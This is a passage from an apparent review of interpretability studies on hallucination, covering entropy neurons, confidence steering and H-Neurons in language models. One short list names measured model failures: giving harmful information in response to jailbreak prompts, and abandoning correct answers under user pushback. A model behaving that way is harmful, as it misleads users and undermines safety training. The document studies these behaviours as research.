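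In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) studied a case in which a model's errors can become right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions, varying from 0 to 100% the share of facts that each model did not already know. Models trained on a larger share of unknown facts answered other questions less accurately, particularly after longer training.

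Dimakopoulos and colleagues then looked for SAE latents in the middle layer whose average activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They selected a latent only if its change ranked among the 1,000 largest in all 1,000 resamplings of the data. They used one latent at a time to steer the model trained only on unknown facts, and tuned the strength for the most promising ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

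| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | Same model, best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

The best latent recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. The models had not been trained to abstain, so the gain came from more correct answers rather than from refusals. For the leading latents, the model trained on known facts also gave 72 to 87% of the newly correct answers. Latents that showed no trend during fine-tuning mostly had little effect or reduced accuracy. The gains held on separate test questions, averaging 21.2% of the unsteered accuracy, compared with 23.0% on the questions used for tuning.

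Steering may not have undone the change that caused the errors. In Llama, the largest gain came from lowering a latent that training on unknown facts had already lowered. The best interventions also pushed activations well beyond their values in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

Some of the gain may come from a bias towards certain kinds of answer. One of the Llama latents responds to cities and countries, and more than half of the improvement from suppressing it was on questions about a country of origin. These questions have few plausible answers, so a shift towards common countries could correct some answers without restoring access to particular facts. Suppressing control latents that also respond to geography but show no trend during fine-tuning would help to test this.

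### Causing a refusal and causing a false answer

The recognition latents influence whether a chat model answers, but have little effect on which false answer it gives. When the Anthropic researchers raised the activation of the known-entity features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. The question had activated features for sports, which supplied the candidate answers. In the Karpathy example, his association with deep learning made a famous paper on that subject a plausible guess.

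A known-entity feature can cause a model to invent an answer instead of abstaining, as with the invented birthday, even if the model has no right answer to give. Suppressing the feature can prevent the error, but of the results here, only those in *MoRFI* show a substantial net gain in right answers from changing a latent.

A latent's role can also change with training. Ferrando and colleagues found the unknown-entity latents in base models, which have not been trained to refuse questions about unknown entities. When the Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". In that setting, a latent for unfamiliar names could predict a made-up answer without helping to prevent it. Chat training seems to connect the same signal to refusal, so a latent that only accompanies errors in a base model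 may help prevent them in its chat version.

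## Neurons that set the model's confidence

Recognition latents affect whether a chat model answers. Some neurons in the last layer instead affect how confident the model is in its next token, mostly without changing the ranking of tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds, entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and higher when the model is less certain.

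### Lower confidence in the same answer

Suppose three possible answers have logits of 3, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, but a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer.

Halving the logits does matter if the model samples its answer from these probabilities. The error rate then rises from 33% to 49% if the first answer is right, and falls from 76% to 69% if the second is right. It also matters if a system abstains whenever the top probability is below, say, 0.6. Such a system would give the first answer before the logits were halved and abstain afterwards, whether or not that answer was right.

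The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower confidence can reduce the loss when the model's top-ranked token is wrong. In the example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the first answer is correct, and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third is. A neuron that lowers confidence when the top-ranked token is likely to be wrong can reduce the average loss without making any prediction more accurate.

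### How entropy neurons work

Entropy neurons lower confidence through the final LayerNorm, which shrinks all the logits when the residual stream gets longer. If a neuron writes a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes 12% longer. If the vector itself adds nothing to the logits, logits of 3, 2 and 1 then shrink to 2.68, 1.79 and 0.89.

Most long output vectors would also change individual logits. Entropy neurons largely avoid this because their output vectors point in directions that have little effect on the logits when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. For about the last dozen of the 768 directions, the amplification was close to zero. Six neurons in the last layer had unusually long output vectors that lay almost entirely in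 this "effective null space". Training penalises large weights, so the length of these vectors suggests that the model uses them.

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding matrix, then took the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, and adding an equal amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

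They tested the mechanism by ablating one neuron at a time. If n is the neuron's activation, n̄ its average and w its output vector, mean ablation changes the final residual stream h to

h′ = h + (n̄ − n)·w

They then compared two effects on the loss, averaged over tokens:

total effect = average of |loss(W·LN(h)) − loss(W·LN(h′))|

direct effect = average of |loss(W·LN(h)) − loss(W·LN*(h′))|

Here W is the unembedding matrix, LN is LayerNorm, and LN* is LayerNorm with its divisor fixed at the standard deviation of the original h. The share of the total effect that passes through the change in LayerNorm's divisor is 1 − direct/total. A neuron with a total effect of 0.010 and a direct effect of 0.002 would have a share of 80%.

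On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Methods that hold the LayerNorm factor fixed when splitting the logits into contributions would miss most of these neurons' effect.

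Both formulas use absolute values, so they don't show whether a neuron helps. Stolfo and colleagues therefore tested one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small by limiting its activation to its average. They found that the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

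### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 by replacing the divisor in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuning the model to help it adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

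In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons had no effect. Fine-tuning explains part of this difference, because the neurons also mattered less in a copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. But the effect disappeared completely only in the version without LayerNorm. That version divides by a fixed number, so the neurons could have affected the loss only directly. The lack of any effect therefore supports the proposed mechanism, in which the neurons act through LayerNorm.

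The version without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. (The paper prints the original's gap as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons is only part of the reason. Without LayerNorm, the attention and MLP blocks also receive more variable inputs, which could affect confidence.

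### Token-frequency neurons

Each token-frequency neuron directly raises or lowers every token's logit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. This moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible default when the context gives little information about the next token.

Stolfo and colleagues identified token frequency neurons in Pythia-410M, whose training data are public. They ablated each neuron in the last layer, then restored the component of the logits along the frequency direction. For some neurons, restoring it removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss.

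The example they studied most closely suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, although one might expect such a neuron to lower confidence by promoting common ones. This brings the predictions closer to the actual token frequencies. Their explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than those tokens occur. Like the entropy neuron, this neuron increases the loss when the model is right.

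Because token-frequency neurons affect tokens differently, they can change the model's top-ranked answer when two candidates are close in probability. For instance, a neuron that promoted common tokens could make the model output a famous wrong name instead of an obscure correct one. But Stolfo and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, so their results don't show how often this happens with factual questions.

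### Copying from the context

Entropy neurons also respond when a model copies from its context. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model became much more confident during the repetition because of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence of the passage lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. The neuron's activation fell sharply when the researchers disabled three induction heads.

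This raised the possibility that entropy neurons restrain copying itself. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can continue with the context's answer (Italy), the remembered answer (France) or neither. The researchers mean-ablated about ten entropy neurons in each of the larger models and compared the result with ablating 100 random sets of the same size. The table groups answers by their type before ablation and shows the percentage of each group that switched to the context's answer.

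| Model | From neither, entropy neurons | From neither, random neurons | From memory, entropy neurons | From memory, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. Their results support this mainly for answers that matched neither the context nor the model's memory. Ablating the neurons moved more answers from memory to context than random ablations did in only two models, Mistral-7B and, slightly, Phi-1.5. It moved fewer in the other three, so there is little evidence that these neurons generally favour memory over the context.

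The overall effect was also small, with only 0.1 to 1.0% of all answers changing source. This is expected because the models always chose the most likely token, and rescaling the logits can't change which token that is. In Llama and Mistral, which add no constant after the final normalisation, the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual logits.

The replacement value mattered far more. When the researchers set Llama's entropy neurons to an unusually high value instead of their average, 99.5% of the answers changed source. A value that high probably disrupts the model in ways that reveal little about what the neurons normally do.

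*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied the same interaction in questions about a supplied passage, using correct answers during which the induction heads were especially active. Compared with ablating random heads, ablating the five strongest induction heads made these answers less likely and raised the entropy. It also tended to reduce the activation of the entropy neurons. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Copying therefore makes the model more confident, and the entropy neurons partly counteract this.

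According to Kuleshova and colleagues, this is why correct answers taken from a document can look uncertain and trigger false alarms in entropy-based detectors. They propose multiplying the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. Compared with average entropy alone, this raised the AUROC for answers about passages from 0.74 to 0.79 in Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.82 in Mistral-7B. The gains are weak evidence for their explanation, because the measure of inactivity also predicts errors by itself, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 in four tests. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and check whether entropy then separates right from wrong answers better.

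### Abstaining and stating a level of confidence

Training a model to follow instructions also changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, and concludes that these neurons can't explain the change. But it compares the neurons' output weights, so the neurons could still be more or less active after training.

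Other internal signals affect whether a model abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. From questions the model had answered correctly, they took the average activation when it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average when it only narrowly did, to get a steering vector. The vectors they added were at most 6% as long as the residual stream, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used to induce refusals.

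The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Between these two settings, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%, and right answers from about 20% to 50%. Steering towards low confidence therefore prevented many errors, but it also reduced right answers by almost the same proportion as wrong ones.

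A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that option is the most likely, so the measure nearly restates the outcome. The experiment shows that the direction controls the choice between answering and abstaining, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of confidence drives that choice.

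The confidence a model states in words depends on more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), a model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Steering at the line break after the answer changed the rating, but steering at the last token before the answer did not. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating more than copying it from another high-confidence answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

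Stated confidence can also be changed without making it more accurate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B as it rated its confidence on maths problems without solving them. Steering moved the average rating from 45% to as low as 18% and as high as 86%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction that predicted these ratings was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicted accuracy, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Directions computed as differences of means weaken the evidence that these are two separate signals, since their similarity was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

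*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar direction to make models express more doubt when repeated answers to the same question disagreed in meaning. On one set of factual questions, this reduced the share of confident wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 40.2% to 26.2%. Of this 14-point drop, 6.5 points came from wrong answers that the model still gave but now hedged, and the other 7.5 came from giving fewer wrong answers. The share of right answers also fell by 3 points, while refusals rose by 10.5 points. Right answers became less frequent in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the method did not correct errors overall. Random vectors of similar size reduced confident wrong answers to 35.2%, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the chosen direction.

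## Small sets of neurons associated with hallucination

Entropy and token-frequency neurons are distinguished by their effect on the logits. Researchers have also looked for neurons that are more active when an answer is wrong. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict hallucination. It calls them hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons, and argues that these neurons influence the model's behaviour.

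### How a classifier selects the neurons

Gao and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".

For every neuron and token, they measured how much the neuron contributed to the output of its MLP block. If a is the neuron's activation and w its output vector, this measure, called CETT, is

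CETT = ‖a·w‖ / ‖MLP output‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.3 writes a vector of length 0.6. If the whole block's output has length 30, the neuron's CETT is 0.02. The researchers averaged this value over the answer tokens of each response, and separately over its other tokens.

They then trained a logistic regression to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from the answer tokens of right responses and from all other tokens. (The paper's formula for the labels swaps right and wrong, but the text makes the intention clear.) Including the other tokens helps exclude neurons that are active throughout a response. An L1 penalty sets most of the weights to zero:

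total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. The H-Neurons are those with a positive weight, so a larger contribution from one makes the classifier more likely to predict an error. They make up about nine of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (0.02 per thousand) and about 160 in Mistral-7B (0.35 per thousand).

A positive weight doesn't show what a neuron does. CETT measures only the magnitude of a neuron's output, so a neuron that promotes the wrong answer can have the same value as one that opposes it. Averaging over the whole answer also mixes causes with consequences. For example, a neuron may be active during the second half of a wrong name because the model has already written the first half.

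### Detection compared with random neurons

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new responses, half of them hallucinated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on responses to trivia questions and to questions about invented entities, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

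| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random neurons | Invented entities, H-Neurons | Invented entities, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

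On trivia, the H-Neurons were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate at detecting hallucination than random neurons. On invented entities, they did well in five models, but in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy was 43.1%, which is worse than guessing.

The high scores on invented entities may also be easier to reach than they look. Any facts a model gives about an invented medicine are false, so the responses without hallucinations presumably admit ignorance or question the premise. A classifier may therefore only need to distinguish these responses from ordinary answers, which could explain why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

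The classifiers also predicted errors in the base models, so the signal exists before chat training. But as with the latents for unknown entities, it may play different roles in the base and chat models.

### What scaling the neurons changes

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They had already measured performance on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed, as one of two criteria for choosing the strength of the L1 penalty, but they do not report those figures. The results they report concern four kinds of compliance:

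- accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats
- following a document that contains false information
- abandoning a correct answer after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- giving harmful information in response to a prompt designed to bypass safety training

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. In some cases the trend was uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pushback first rose and then fell.

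Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one form of it, because a model that invents an answer is meeting the user's expectation of an answer. The experiment supports the claim about compliance better than the claim about hallucination. Accepting a false premise or giving in to pushback can produce false statements, but neither explains why a model gets a plain question wrong. Following a false document isn't a contextual hallucination, since the answer agrees with the text. On NQ-Swap, one of the tests used for retrieval heads, following the document is the correct behaviour.

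The study reports no control in which randomly chosen neurons were scaled. Such a control would show how much of the change is specific to these neurons, although general damage is unlikely to explain all of the results, because suppression and amplification tended to have opposite effects. The selection process also doesn't fit the conclusion well. The classifier was trained on right and wrong answers, with refusals excluded, so it didn't directly learn to distinguish complying from declining.

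### Scaling and steering tested on wrong answers

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) measured wrong answers directly. They selected neurons separately for six subject areas, including trivia, law and computer code. Classifiers using these neurons predicted errors within an area with an average AUROC of 0.783, but transferred poorly to other areas. They then scaled the selected neurons' activations in three models, using 200 new questions per area.

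Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). If each model answered all 1,200 questions, that is about seven more errors in 3,600 answers. Tripling the activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are useful for diagnosis but too few to control hallucination.

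Vaddi and Vaddi's test could have missed an effect on compliance. Five of the six tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a security flaw, offered a fixed set of answers, so a model that became less willing to answer could not have abstained. They also left out the division by the length of the MLP output when they computed CETT, so their neurons may differ from those the original method would select.

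In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on medical questions, three of them trained on medical text. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the neurons of the layer where detection worked best, and the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Probes that used 500 random neurons from the same layer did nearly as well, at 0.76 to 0.86. Carefully selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50.

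This looks like a hallucination signal spread over many neurons, but part of it probably reflects where the questions came from. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, was wrong on 74% of questions from a medical licensing exam but on only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions. By the published error counts, a detector that knew nothing except the dataset would have the following AUROC:

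| Model | Dataset alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Recognising the dataset could explain nearly all of the probe's success on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. Five hundred random neurons are probably enough to recognise it, since the datasets differ in format and style. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the exam questions alone, the AUROC for these two models was only 0.58 and 0.59. For Llama it was 0.79, so that model has a stronger signal within a single dataset.

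The researchers also steered the models by changing activations in the same layer. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so any advantage of the selected neurons was small. Making the intervention stronger didn't reliably make answers more or less accurate. The researchers also tried steering along the difference of means and along the direction in which activations varied most. They compared targeted steering with controls once for each pairing of model and dataset, and none of the 16 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. A few of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have detected only large effects.

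Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find a significant effect. They repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and kept two to ten neurons per dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after they scaled the neurons.

| Model and questions | Unmodified | H-Neurons set to zero | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
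|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Suppressing the neurons made Gemma (p < 0.001) and MedGemma (p = 0.026) less accurate, which Cavus and colleagues take as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But if the neurons caused errors, suppressing them should have made the models more accurate. In Gemma, suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The significance tests compared suppression with the unmodified model, so they don't show that the 1-point difference is reliable.

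Doubling the activations lowered accuracy too, as one would expect if any change to these neurons disturbs the model slightly. The neurons may also help produce correct answers. Or suppression may have made the models more cautious, which could have lowered accuracy because refusals were scored as incorrect. Cavus and colleagues didn't report refusals separately or test whether unrelated abilities had suffered, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

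### Why the selected neurons are partly arbitrary

The L1 penalty is a good way to find a small set of predictors, but it selects almost arbitrarily between neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but B's contribution is 2% larger. The classifier can make the same predictions with a weight of 1 on A or 0.98 on B. The smaller weight incurs a smaller penalty, so B gets all the weight and A gets none. In a different sample of questions, noise may cause A to be selected instead.

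An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, would keep both neurons. A single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two weights of 0.5 give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Neither penalty depends on which neuron affects the answer. If only A does, an L1 classifier may still select B, and suppressing B will then not change the answer.

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for this and related problems. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 4B. "Overlap" is the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 have about six in common.

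| Check | Warning sign | Trivia | Biomedical | Web questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between selections from resampled training data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of L1 neurons that L2 also ranks highest | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Effect of suppression compared with random neurons in the same layers | no clear difference | 47.2% against 48.2% correct | not tested | not tested |
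| Neurons in common with the trivia set | close to none | – | 4 | 1 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute outside the set. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb, but most of the results are well past them. Vaddi and Vaddi likewise found an average overlap of 0.467 when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds. The problem extends beyond hallucination. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.05 to 0.19 between the neurons that an L1 classifier selected and those with the highest individual AUROC in the same data.

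The selection isn't entirely arbitrary, however. Four neurons appeared in both the trivia and the biomedical set, far more than expected by chance among 348,160 neurons. One of them, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's biomedical set. The classifier may therefore be selecting somewhat arbitrarily from groups of neurons that carry a stable signal.

The number of selected neurons also depends partly on the method. Vankadaru and colleagues used an L1 penalty and kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in a single layer, or 15 to 27% of the neurons there. They had about 21,000 examples per model, ten times as many as Gao and colleagues, and an L1 classifier generally keeps more neurons when it has more data or a weaker penalty. The finding that fewer than one in a thousand neurons can predict hallucination is therefore weak evidence about how many help produce it.

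A signal is sparse if a few neurons are enough to read it. Localisation is a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour to depend on particular neurons that others can't replace. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of neurons that come closer to meeting it. For example, nine neurons in seven layers passed tests of necessity and sufficiency for adding the plural "-s", as did seven neurons for copying from the context. On prompts where a group had passed, the researchers removed every possible subset to find which neurons mattered most. These behaviours are narrow and have a predictable output, whereas wrong answers can have many causes.

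### Small groups with larger effects

Other studies have found that changing a few neurons can affect accuracy. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than their correlation with errors. They used only TruthfulQA questions that the model answered correctly, each with a true and a false option. For each neuron, they moved the activation in 20 steps from a baseline to its actual value and added up the estimated changes in each option's probability. They kept neurons that consistently favoured the true option.

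In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 37 of these neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. The effect was smaller in OLMo-2-7B, where zeroing 655 neurons lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.4%.

A small set of neurons can therefore matter a lot if researchers choose it by its effect. However, these neurons support correct answers. Removing them causes errors, but the experiment doesn't show that they fail when the model makes a mistake on its own. The test is also narrow, because the model only chooses between the letters A and B. A model that had only lost the relevant information would score about 50%, so the drop to 43.3% suggests that removing the neurons pushed Llama towards false answers or sometimes kept it from giving a valid letter.

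The best evidence that suppressing error-related neurons can reduce errors comes from a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct list academic papers on a topic and checked each paper's title, authors, year, venue and DOI. To make the selection of neurons more stable, they combined the L1 penalty with a small L2 penalty, repeated the procedure on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in each field.

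| Field | Unmodified | That field's neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Suppression raised accuracy by about 6 points each for titles and authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. It did better than random suppression in four of the five fields, but the overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

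Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gain in titles comes from six or seven entries. The control result is also strange, because removing at most 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million shouldn't lower title accuracy by 16 points, and random neurons had almost no effect in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. Perhaps even a slight disturbance makes the model list different papers. If so, the improvement may come partly from the model switching to better-known papers rather than correcting details of the same ones.

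Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced the share of correct titles to 4.7%. But it also reduced accuracy on every other field to below 11%, which looks more like general damage than a specific increase in false titles. Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison.

### Compliance, a distributed signal or too weak an intervention

The compliance explanation accounts for Gao and colleagues' results and is compatible with other studies in which suppressing H-Neurons did not reduce errors. If H-Neurons make a model more willing to answer, suppressing them should make it abstain more often without giving it more knowledge. Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks mostly did not allow abstaining, and Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as errors. However, this is only a possible way to reconcile the results until someone counts abstentions separately and compares the H-Neurons with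 random neurons.

If the signal is distributed, the H-Neurons are a sample of a much larger group. The correlated substitutes in Gemma support this, as do the random neurons in the medical models, although differences between datasets weaken that evidence. Suppressing a few neurons would then have little effect because the others carry the same information, which is redundancy rather than self-repair. A distributed signal could still influence answers, but Vankadaru and colleagues also found no reliable effect when they steered along whole directions in a layer.

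The interventions may also have been too weak. In justifying the scaling method, Gao and colleagues assume that each neuron contributes a negligible part of its block's output. If a neuron contributes 1%, tripling its activation adds only 2% to that output. Yet zeroing 37 neurons lowered Llama's accuracy by 19 points in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the set can't be the whole explanation. The way researchers select the neurons probably matters more.

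For now, H-Neurons are best regarded as predictors of factual errors that may also somewhat influence compliance. Researchers could test this further by suppressing the H-Neurons and their close correlates on questions where the model is free to abstain, and comparing the results with those from suppressing random groups of neurons of the same size and total contribution. If the H-Neurons promote compliance, wrong answers should turn into abstentions. If they help cause the model to choose a false answer over a true one it knows, some wrong answers should become right. If neither happens more often than with the random groups, the H-Neurons probably only accompany the errors.

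## Whether causally tested signals predict errors better on new kinds of input

The H-Neurons suggest that a detector can predict errors without reading a signal that causes them, at least on questions similar to its training examples. On unfamiliar questions, a signal that the model uses to produce its answer might predict errors better than one that only accompanies them.

### The argument for causal signals

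A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so if later layers use a variable to compute the answer, a given value of it should affect them in much the same way in any prompt. But a correlation between errors and topic, answer length or answer letter comes from a particular dataset, so it may disappear or reverse in another.

The argument has two weak points. A variable that controls the answer may not show whether the answer is right, because later layers use a wrong value the same way they use a correct one. The model may also stop using the variable when a prompt is unfamiliar.

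### Locating a variable with interchange interventions

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the argument mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task they took a high-level causal model from earlier research, which is a small program whose variables should correspond to parts of the network. In one task, the network answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $2 and $8? Item: $5." The program checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers "yes" if both are true.

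To find where the network stores the result of a check, they used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the high-level model predicts what the patch should do. They ran the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, then replaced part of the base activation:

h(base) → h(base) + QᵀQ·(h(source) − h(base))

The rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace supposed to hold the variable. The rest of the activation stays the same. Suppose the base prompt asks whether $5 is between $2 and $8, and the source prompt asks the same about $9. Copying the upper-bound check from the source should change the answer from "yes" to "no", but copying the lower-bound check should not change it, because both prices are above $2.

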